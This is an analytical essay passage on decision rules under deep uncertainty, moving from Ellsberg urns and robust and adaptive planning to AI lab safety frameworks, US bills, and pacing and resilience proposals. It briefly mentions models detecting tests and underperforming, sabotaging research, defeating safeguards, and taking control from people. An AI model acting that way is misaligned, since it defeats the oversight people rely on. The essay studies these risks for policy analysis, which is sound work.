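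In their next case, each urn contains ten marbles and ten of the twenty are black, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. The chance of black is still one half, because any shortage in one urn is a surplus in the other, so the bet is again worth 1. If the person learns that the coin selected urn X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet could be anything from −1 to 3. Under the worst-case rule, the person then declines the bet and gets 0, and would do the same on learning that the coin selected Y. Since they know this in advance, they would pay up to 1 not to be told which urn was selected.

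Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider such behaviour absurd. They add that people who avoid unknown odds can also be swayed by money they have already spent. In their example, a person can pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball in Ellsberg's urn is yellow. If it isn't, they then bet on black or red. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and sticks to their original plan will pay a fee of 3 and later bet on red. If the fee is above 3.33, they won't pay it and will later bet on black, even though they know the same about the ball in both cases.

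They think people avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's experiment because of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it. The habit is a mistake when nobody can tamper with the urn. That may explain the experiment, but a warning against the habit is not enough for the public health official, who also faces unknown odds and has no opponent.

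The economist Marciano Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, replies that people refuse the information to avoid being led to a choice they would now reject, not because they dislike information itself. If they could commit in advance to taking the bet whichever urn came up, learning the result would do them no harm. More generally, someone who can commit to any plan can commit to ignoring the evidence, so having it can only add to their options.

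Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already considered a comparison with smokers who throw away their cigarettes. They argue that a smoker can't get rid of the craving by thinking about it, but people can change a decision rule once they see where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that some people will think it over and keep the rule, and that calling them irrational only expresses the critic's own taste.

The objection is strongest in cases like the urns, where the evidence makes the odds vaguer without favouring either option. A safety test usually favours one option, so even a very cautious company usually has a good reason to run it. Minimax regret also avoids the problem in the urn example. Once the person knows the urn, the greatest regret is 1 for betting and 3 for declining, so they take the bet with or without the information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that their criticism does not cover minimax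 regret.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which roughly rules out an option only if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule always permits people to look at free evidence, though it sometimes permits them to pay to avoid it. Its disadvantage is that it gives less guidance. Suppose the company rules out steady growth and thinks the chance of abrupt growth is between 5% and 50%. The rule excludes halting, because staged release is better throughout that range. But it permits both free and staged release, because free release is better at 5% and staged release is better at 50%.

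Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept in *Rejoinder*, their reply to critics, that the standard theory does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. So although the theory gives good reasons to use probabilities consistently when there is evidence for them, it can't supply a probability of abrupt growth to a company that has none.

### Robust decision making

In the early 1990s, researchers at RAND faced this problem with much larger tables. Lempert and Steven Popper (not the philosopher) recall working separately on climate change and on eastern European countries' move from communism to markets, while their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy. Their method, robust decision making, begins with a plan and searches for futures in which it would fail. It aims for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well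 across many different futures though it may be best in none.

As Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) explain in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the people involved in a decision first list four things:

- the actions they could take
- the uncertain factors they cannot control
- the ways in which actions and uncertain factors might combine to produce results
- the measures by which different people would judge those results

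A computer then combines these into hundreds to millions of simulated futures and calculates how well each plan does in each. The analysts look for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most futures, by the standards of people with different values. They then search for the futures in which the leading plan does badly, revise the plan and test it again.

The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of uncertain factors. Ten factors with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, futures, so analysts usually simulate a sample. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that sparse samples can make the results statistically weak. It describes scenario discovery, the search for a plan's failures, as finding the combinations of inputs for which the plan does worse than its alternatives.

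The company's decision illustrates the process. Suppose staged release is worth −20 under abrupt growth if the checks miss the danger and 0 if they catch it. The −2 in the table then corresponds to checks that catch 90% of dangers. But nobody knows how good the checks are, so the analysts try every success rate from 0 to 100%. They count a plan as failing if its regret is more than 5. Staged release then fails only when growth is abrupt and the checks catch fewer than 75% of dangers.

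The analysts might now add a second, equally good check, at a cost of 1 in every future. If the two checks miss dangers independently, the revised plan fails only when each catches fewer than about 55%. If they miss the same dangers, the second check adds only its cost. The company still doesn't know the chance of abrupt growth, but it can partly test whether the two checks miss the same dangers.

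Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, judging plans by four sets of values. No fixed policy was robust, whether staying on course, speeding up slightly or making a crash effort. They then tried policies that set a ten-year environmental target and adjusted each year to meet it. One of these, "No Increase", did badly in some futures. The most promising plan, "Safety Valve", relaxed its target if costs became too high.

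They then asked a group of RAND experts, standing in for the public, to imagine surprises that broke with current trends, and added these to the simulations. Finally, they described the futures in which even Safety Valve did badly, so that decision-makers could see what they would be betting on by adopting it. The study was a demonstration and made no policy recommendations.

Lempert and colleagues argue that people can shape the distant future without predicting it. Their example is the American policy of containing Soviet communism, which worked after 40 years almost exactly as its designers intended. But they admit that luck played a part, and they chose the example knowing how it had turned out, so it shows that such plans can succeed but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

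### Counting futures is not measuring probability

A plan that succeeds in 90% of the simulated futures does not necessarily have a 90% chance of success. The analysts chose which futures to simulate, and a different choice could give a very different percentage.

For example, suppose a plan fails if some quantity grows by more than 10% a year, and analysts consider growth rates from 1% to 20%. The plan fails in 53% of their simulations if they space them evenly by growth rate, but in only 5% if they space them evenly by doubling time, which runs from about 70 years down to 3.8. Both samples cover the same range, and neither spacing is obviously the neutral one. Gilboa and colleagues object similarly to giving every possibility equal probability when one knows nothing.

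Analysts can avoid this problem by using the simulations only to find out where a plan fails, because the plan fails above 10% growth however they space the runs. But they still have to choose the range of futures to simulate, and someone could add more extreme futures until the plan fails or leave them out to protect it.

### What a robust plan costs

A robust plan usually gives up some performance in the future that people expect. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as trading slightly worse expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. The paper uses a combined model of the climate and the economy to compare spending on emissions cuts under different decision rules.

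Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared expected utility, a precautionary approach and three versions of robustness on a simpler problem. A community benefits from activities that pollute a lake, but above some unknown level of pollution the lake suddenly fills with algae. The three versions of robustness led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the community has enough options.

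A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each tonne of pollution brings a benefit of 1, and that ruining the lake costs 100. Expert A thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 60 tonnes. Expert B thinks it could be anywhere between 30 and 60. Here is the expected value of three possible limits:

| Limit on pollution | If A is right | If B is right | Greatest regret |
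|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | 50 | −17 | 47 |
| 36 tonnes | 36 | 16 | 14 |
| 30 tonnes | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Someone who maximises expected value chooses 50 tonnes if they give B less than a 30% chance of being right, and 30 tonnes if they give B more. A small change of opinion near 30% can therefore move the limit by 20 tonnes. Minimax regret gives 36 tonnes, which is at most 14 worse than the best limit, whichever expert is right. Compared with following A, the community loses 14 if A is right and gains 33 if B is right.

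Different measures of robustness can also lead to different plans, as they do in this calculation. The limit with the best worst case is 30 tonnes, while minimax regret gives 36. A council that wants the highest limit worth at least 20 under either expert would choose about 34. These answers are close together, as in Lempert and Collins's study, and all are far from 50. The results may differ more in other problems. On the company's payoff table, for instance, maximin and minimax regret lead to different plans, and the company has to decide whether it cares more about losses or about missed opportunities.

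### Signposts and triggers

A plan can leave some decisions for later. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a method described by Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), planners set out several possible sequences of actions. They monitor signposts, such as the sea level, and switch to another sequence when a signpost reaches a value chosen in advance, called a trigger.

The planners begin by asking when each policy would stop working. A dyke, for instance, may protect a town until the sea has risen by half a metre. They then work out what could replace each policy and how long the replacement would take, and map the possible routes from one policy to the next. They can put off the expensive choices, but they must avoid early actions that would close off a route they may need.

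A trigger has to allow time to act. If a policy fails at a level *F*, the quantity rises by at most *v* a year, and the next action takes *T* years to complete, the trigger should be no higher than

*F* − *vT*.

Suppose the town's dyke is safe until the sea has risen by 50 cm, a higher one takes 15 years to build, and the sea will rise by at most 1 cm a year. The trigger should then be at 35 cm. If the sea rises by only 0.4 cm a year, the town will not reach the trigger for almost 90 years. If it rises by 2 cm a year during construction, it will have risen by 65 cm when the new dyke is ready, and the plan will fail.

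Adaptive planning therefore still needs a forecast, but a much easier one. The town only needs to estimate the most the sea could rise in the time it takes to build a dyke, rather than predict the sea level in 2100.

The choice of signpost also matters. Suppose that a flood that used to come once in 100 years now comes once in 50. The chance of seeing none in the next 20 years falls only from 82% to 67%, so waiting for such a flood reveals very little. Minor floods are more useful. If a town used to have one a year on average and the rate doubles, a trigger set at 16 floods in ten years will detect the change about 84% of the time, with a false alarm rate of only about 5%.

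The company could also use a signpost, waiting to see whether a warning sign appears, then halting if it does and releasing freely if it doesn't. Suppose steady growth is again ruled out, and the sign appears in 90% of cases of abrupt growth and 20% of cases of slow growth. This plan averages 8 under slow growth and −2 under abrupt growth. Staged release yields 7 and −2, so the signpost plan is at least as good whatever the odds. If the sign appears in only 80% of abrupt cases, the plan averages −4 under abrupt growth and beats staged release only if the probability of abrupt growth is below 1 in 3.

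This example assumes that the company loses nothing by waiting, that the warning sign comes early enough, and that the company knows how reliable the sign is. Towns have long records of floods, but a company that has never seen abrupt growth has no record of what precedes it. The lake poses a similar problem if it looks healthy until it crosses the threshold.

Haasnoot and colleagues applied their method to water management in the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, where the plan has to allow for changes in climate, technology, the economy and politics. They concluded that the approach was worth further use and testing. Their work shows that planners can use the method on a real river system. It is too early to compare a long-term plan published in 2013 with its full results, so there is not yet evidence that the method leads to better outcomes than ordinary planning.

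A trigger also works only if people act on it. A town that has agreed on a 35 cm trigger may hesitate when it has to pay for a new dyke, especially if its leaders can dispute the measurements. Planners can make both harder by deciding beforehand who takes the measurements and who must act.

### Futures that nobody put in the model

The main objection to all these methods is that people still have to think of the futures to test. Before the release of the prickly-pear moth, for example, an analyst might have simulated a million combinations of weather, breeding rates and cactus growth. If the model left out native plants, none of those runs could have shown the moth eating them.

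Lempert and colleagues answer that a simulated future only has to be close enough to the real one to show how the plan would do. This is often a good answer, because many causes can have the same effect on a plan. For example, a planner who tests a dyke against a two-metre rise in sea level learns how it would do whether the rise comes from melting ice or from a cause that nobody has thought of.

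The answer fails when the surprise affects something the model leaves out. For example, a tall dyke does not protect against water that comes up through the ground behind it. Asking people to imagine surprises, as the RAND team did, can add some missing possibilities. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) addresses the same problem by studying disruptive events in scenarios. But nobody can check that a list of surprises is complete.

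The rules for choosing a plan have the same weakness. If the company adds a column for "something else" to its table, it has no payoffs to put there. Under maximin, the choice then depends on which plan the company imagines doing worst in a future it can't describe, and under minimax regret it depends on the largest gap the company can imagine.

Break-even reasoning is still somewhat useful. Suppose the company gives abrupt growth a 5% chance, something unlisted 10% and slow growth 85%. On the listed futures alone, free release beats staged release by 0.85 × 3 − 0.05 × 18, or 1.65. Staged release comes out ahead overall only if free release would do more than 16.5 worse in the unlisted future, a gap nearly as large as the 18 under abrupt growth. If the chance of something unlisted is instead 30% and the chance of slow growth 65%, a gap of more than 3.5 is enough.

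The company can't calculate the real gap, but it can consider what would cause one. Staged release limits the damage from a surprise if the company can notice the problem early and withdraw the system. It protects much less if the first stage does the harm, or if the checks cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

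## Policies for AI systems whose abilities cannot be foreseen

AI companies and governments already have to choose policies without knowing what the next system will do. Some companies promise to add particular safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of ability. Some legislators want to require government approval for each new system or to limit how fast abilities grow. Other people would rather strengthen society's general defences, or make mistakes easier to find and undo. Each of these policies depends on knowing something in advance, though none needs a full forecast.

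### Acting early or acting late

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI abilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to limit the harm. To ease the dilemma, the report mentions that developers can agree on safeguards that take effect if new evidence of risk emerges, or governments can require evidence of safety before a system's release.

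Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should wait for. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues argued that policies requiring a large commitment from a government should meet a high standard of evidence, because legislators might otherwise regulate too much, too little, or the wrong risks.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is skewed. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release, and researchers can document familiar harms more easily than unprecedented ones. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research as a way to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and protect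 whistleblowers.

Bommasani and colleagues also want more research and openness, so the two groups could support many of the same early laws. For example, a disclosure law could let outsiders check METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

There is more disagreement about dangers that have never occurred. These harms have no record yet, so a strict enough standard of evidence would prevent governments from acting in time. But people can imagine more dangers than a government can act on.

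### If-then commitments

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky proposed a compromise in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has it, or to delay the model until they are ready. This is a plan with a signpost and a trigger. The developer doesn't have to know when a model will reach the capability threshold, but does have to know which abilities to test for, how to recognise them and what would contain them.

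Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies of this kind for frontier models, the most capable ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
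- replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones
- carry out sabotage, in a setting where people rely on it heavily, that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to acting alone on the industry-wide recommendations.

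It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the one for automated research shows. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress, with further acceleration likely. Even METR's eleven-week study could not establish whether the pace had doubled at Anthropic, because its range for the speed-up there includes values below and above two.

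OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has a High level, at which OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing a model, and a Critical level, at which it must also have them during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because it generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

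OpenAI has since had to apply the policy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That summer, AI agents in several companies' tests behaved in ways the designers had not planned for, and OpenAI cites one such incident as its other reason for slowing down. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other Astra jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules.

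OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence instead of waiting until it was sure, but it was still building some of the safeguards when it learned that it might already need them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach these levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

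Anthropic goes slightly further on this point. It will commission an outside review if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the risk report omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. But Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately.

### How far abilities grow before the safeguards are ready

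Suppose a company tests its best model every three months, takes a month to interpret the results, and needs four more months to build the safeguards. The company keeps training better models throughout. In the worst case, it crosses the threshold just after a test, so the safeguards arrive eight months late. If ability doubles every *d* months and the total delay is *τ* months, the best model will by then exceed the threshold by a factor of

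2^(*τ*/*d*).

The next table uses METR's time horizon as the measure of ability. Its columns show METR's original doubling time of seven months, the recent one of 4.3 months, and half the recent one, in case AI doubles the pace of research.

| Stage | Months since crossing | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 2.15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs its next test | 3 | 1.3 times the threshold | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
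| It decides that the model has crossed | 4 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| The safeguards work | 8 | 2.2 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |

At the recent pace of growth, safeguards designed for a model at the threshold would have to contain one with 3.6 times the time horizon. If the company stops training once it decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that figure falls to 1.9 times. Much of the value of a promise to pause comes from this reduction.

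The company could instead set an alarm below the dangerous level. If the danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours, it should start building safeguards at 40/3.6, or about 11 hours. With the slower doubling time it could wait until 18 hours, but with the fastest it would have to start at 3 hours. Like the town with the dyke, the company needs only an upper limit on growth over the next eight months. Even an upper limit can be hard to estimate. For example, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 looked much too low after seven weeks.

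An early alarm also protects only against gradual growth. If one new training method multiplied a model's horizon by five, the model would pass the 11-hour alarm and the 40-hour threshold at once.

The companies' reporting deadlines also leave time for abilities to grow. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the time horizon grows 2.6-fold in six months at the recent pace. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, in which time the horizon would grow by about 17%. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, and the policy sets no deadline for reaching it.

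### When thresholds fail

**The tests understate ability.** Evaluators may give a model poor tools or instructions, and users may later find better ones. A model may also recognise a test and perform below its ability. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If the true horizon is *u* times the measured one, the company notices the crossing *d* × log₂ *u* months later. When *d* is 4.3, a twofold error adds 4.3 months to the delay, and the excess in the example doubles to 7.3 times the threshold.

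Errors of that size are plausible. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range that extended to 66. If the true figure was 66 hours, a company relying on the central estimate would learn more than ten months late that the model had crossed a threshold. Tests can also overstate what a model does in real work, as Ramez Naam argues they do. The company then pays for safeguards before it needs them, which is usually easier to correct than adding them too late.

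**If nobody listed the dangerous ability**, no test for it exists and the worst-case delay has no limit. The company may learn of the ability only when a model uses it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure.

The companies' lists have changed for reasons largely unrelated to new abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to address manipulation through its terms of service, such as limits on use in political campaigns, and by monitoring how people used its models (Fortune, 2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its thresholds. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets new legal requirements, had risk tiers for both harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation was a familiar danger throughout,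 yet two leading companies disagreed about whether to list it.

A company can partly make up for an incomplete list by monitoring models' behaviour as well as testing their abilities. Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The system checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, however the model goes about them. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

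These categories are broader than a list of abilities, but somebody still had to choose them. Monitoring also starts once a model is acting, so it helps only if people can stop the model before it does serious damage.

**The developer moves the threshold.** Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with the current arrangement, which separates its own plans from its advice for the industry. It issued four more versions by July, one of which revised a capability threshold, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

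Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a company that stops alone may leave the least careful developers to set the pace. The argument has some force, because a leader that pauses can delay the most advanced AI only by the length of its lead. If its nearest rival is two months behind, an eight-month pause gives the world at most two extra months. Anthropic therefore still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

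But the calculation assumes that the rival's progress is independent of the leader's. Rivals may train their models on the leader's outputs or steal its methods, so a pause may slow them too. The reasoning also does not apply to risks inside the company, such as a model that sabotages its developer's research, because a company that pauses avoids creating that risk whatever its rivals do.

OpenAI has a similar exception. Fortune reports that the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If every company has such an exception, one careless release can loosen the rules for all of them.

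In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies' policies contained rules for updating the policy, and eight contained conditions for halting development. A company that can't foresee new abilities needs to revise its thresholds as it learns. But it has the strongest reason to revise a threshold when a valuable model is about to cross it. An outside body could reduce that temptation by approving changes before the company sees the test results.

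### Approval before release and limits on pace

Under a precautionary rule, a developer has to show that a model is safe enough, so uncertainty counts against release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

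Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

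The Trump administration already runs a form of approval for AI models. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had not published its rules, so outsiders did not know which models they covered. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this practice law.

Approval works only as well as the tests behind it. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models submitted are dangerous, and that the tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones but also flag 10% of the safe ones. The regulator then blocks 4 dangerous models and about 10 safe ones, and lets 1 dangerous model through. The share of released models that are dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.2%. But if the tests cover only half of the dangers, about 3 of the 5 dangerous models get through, and the developers of the safe models wait just as long.

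Regulators also need enough staff to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed federal framework and notes that a testing requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing. The framework relies on a new industry of private assessors. The institute suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

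Companies have also tried to influence the legislation. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft from Anthropic was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

Limiting the pace of AI development requires less knowledge of particular dangers. The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

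The delay calculation shows what such a limit could achieve. If safeguards take *τ* months and regulators will tolerate a model that exceeds the threshold by a factor of *k*, the doubling time must be at least

*τ* / log₂ *k*.

With a delay of eight months and a tolerance of a factor of two, ability may double no faster than every eight months, so growth would have to slow to a little over half its recent rate. The regulator would not need to know which new abilities were coming, but it would need a measure of ability that stays accurate and that developers can't easily game. METR's main test suite has already had trouble staying accurate.

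The inputs to an AI system are easier to measure than its abilities. A regulator can count chips and estimate how much computation a training run uses, though a limit on computation doesn't restrict improvements in training methods. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. If a law froze computing power and methods kept improving at the same rate, the gain would still be threefold, which is half as many doublings as without the law.

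In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose starting with limits in the United States and extending them to other countries later. They argue that American limits would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. They put their proposals together in less than a week and call them tentative. If they have overestimated how much Chinese companies depend on American work, the limits would reduce America's lead and do little to slow AI worldwide.

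A law can also take effect too late. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent pace, the time horizon would have grown about 18-fold by then. The emergency powers would help only if officials could recognise a serious and immediate danger without the evaluation system the law is meant to create.

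### Defences that help in any case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with whatever happens. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three sources for such an estimate. Forecasters can't take it from past cases, because nothing similar has happened. They also lack a theory for calculating it, like the one astronomers use for asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does not show that they can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

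After months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A measure justified only if the risk exceeded 1% would have looked sensible to most of the experts and wasteful to most of the superforecasters.

Even an accurate number of this kind would be hard to use. A government considering a licensing law needs to know how much the law would change the risk, which means estimating the risk both with and without the law. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues against people who treat the chance of an AI disaster as fixed, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He concludes that governments should act, so someone can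 reject a fixed probability of disaster without rejecting precaution.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers do, strengthen defences against known threats, require reports of incidents, and protect researchers and whistleblowers. Well-maintained software and reliable backups, for example, help protect a hospital from criminals, careless employees and AI agents. Such measures can be worth their cost even if advanced AI never becomes dangerous, so people can support them without agreeing on how likely that danger is.

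Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some resilience measures, such as encouraging competition and the release of open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They accept this risk because they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. That expectation is also a forecast, but of how quickly organisations will change rather than what researchers will discover.

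Resilience also takes time to build. If attackers can use a new ability within a week and hospitals take six months to update their software, the hospitals are exposed for most of those six months. Delaying the AI system's release would give them time to prepare, so the case for resilience can also support precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for measures that would be worth taking anyway, but it does not show that those measures would be enough against a sudden, very large increase in ability.

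### Finding and undoing mistakes

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper advised governments to make small, "piecemeal" reforms, comparing the results they expected with the results they got and watching for unwanted side effects. He thought a government that remade a whole society at once could not learn from its mistakes, because it would have changed too many things to tell which had failed.

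In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch applies similar reasoning to new technology. He describes the precautionary principle as avoiding everything not known to be safe, and criticises it as "blind pessimism". People who stop creating knowledge still face dangers they haven't foreseen, and have less knowledge to deal with them. Slowing AI research, for instance, could delay a vaccine as well as a weapon. On this view, people should make institutions quick to notice and correct errors, without trying to predict which errors will occur.

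Some American proposals draw on the same idea. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, supports the FRONTIER Act because he thinks rules fixed by legislators can't keep up with AI. He wants competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The sponsors of the SAFE draft say that they designed it to adapt as the technology changes, and that states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

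Freedman's plan should work well for frequent, visible failures but gives less protection against rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a verifier who ignores that risk has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Such a verifier may also be cheaper and quicker than a careful one, and so win more business.

The main reply to Popper and Deutsch is that people can't undo every mistake. A company can withdraw an online AI service within hours, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once thousands of people have copied them. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can't handle threats to human survival by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

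Deutsch could accept much of this, because he also argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people must never destroy the means of correcting mistakes. An AI system that permanently took control away from people would destroy those means, and so would a government that used the fear of AI to ban criticism of its policy. The remaining disagreement is about how likely each outcome is, and how much knowledge people would give up by guarding against it.

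That disagreement matters less when developers can separate the reversible part of a decision from the irreversible part. A developer can offer a new model to a few hundred users through a service it can switch off, and publish the weights later or never. If waiting a month to publish them gives up 1 unit of benefit and the irreversible loss would be 1,000 units, the wait is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that loss by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the loss would be 10 units, the reduction must exceed ten percentage points. This applies only if somebody spends the month looking for problems, since a developer who merely waits learns very little about the model.
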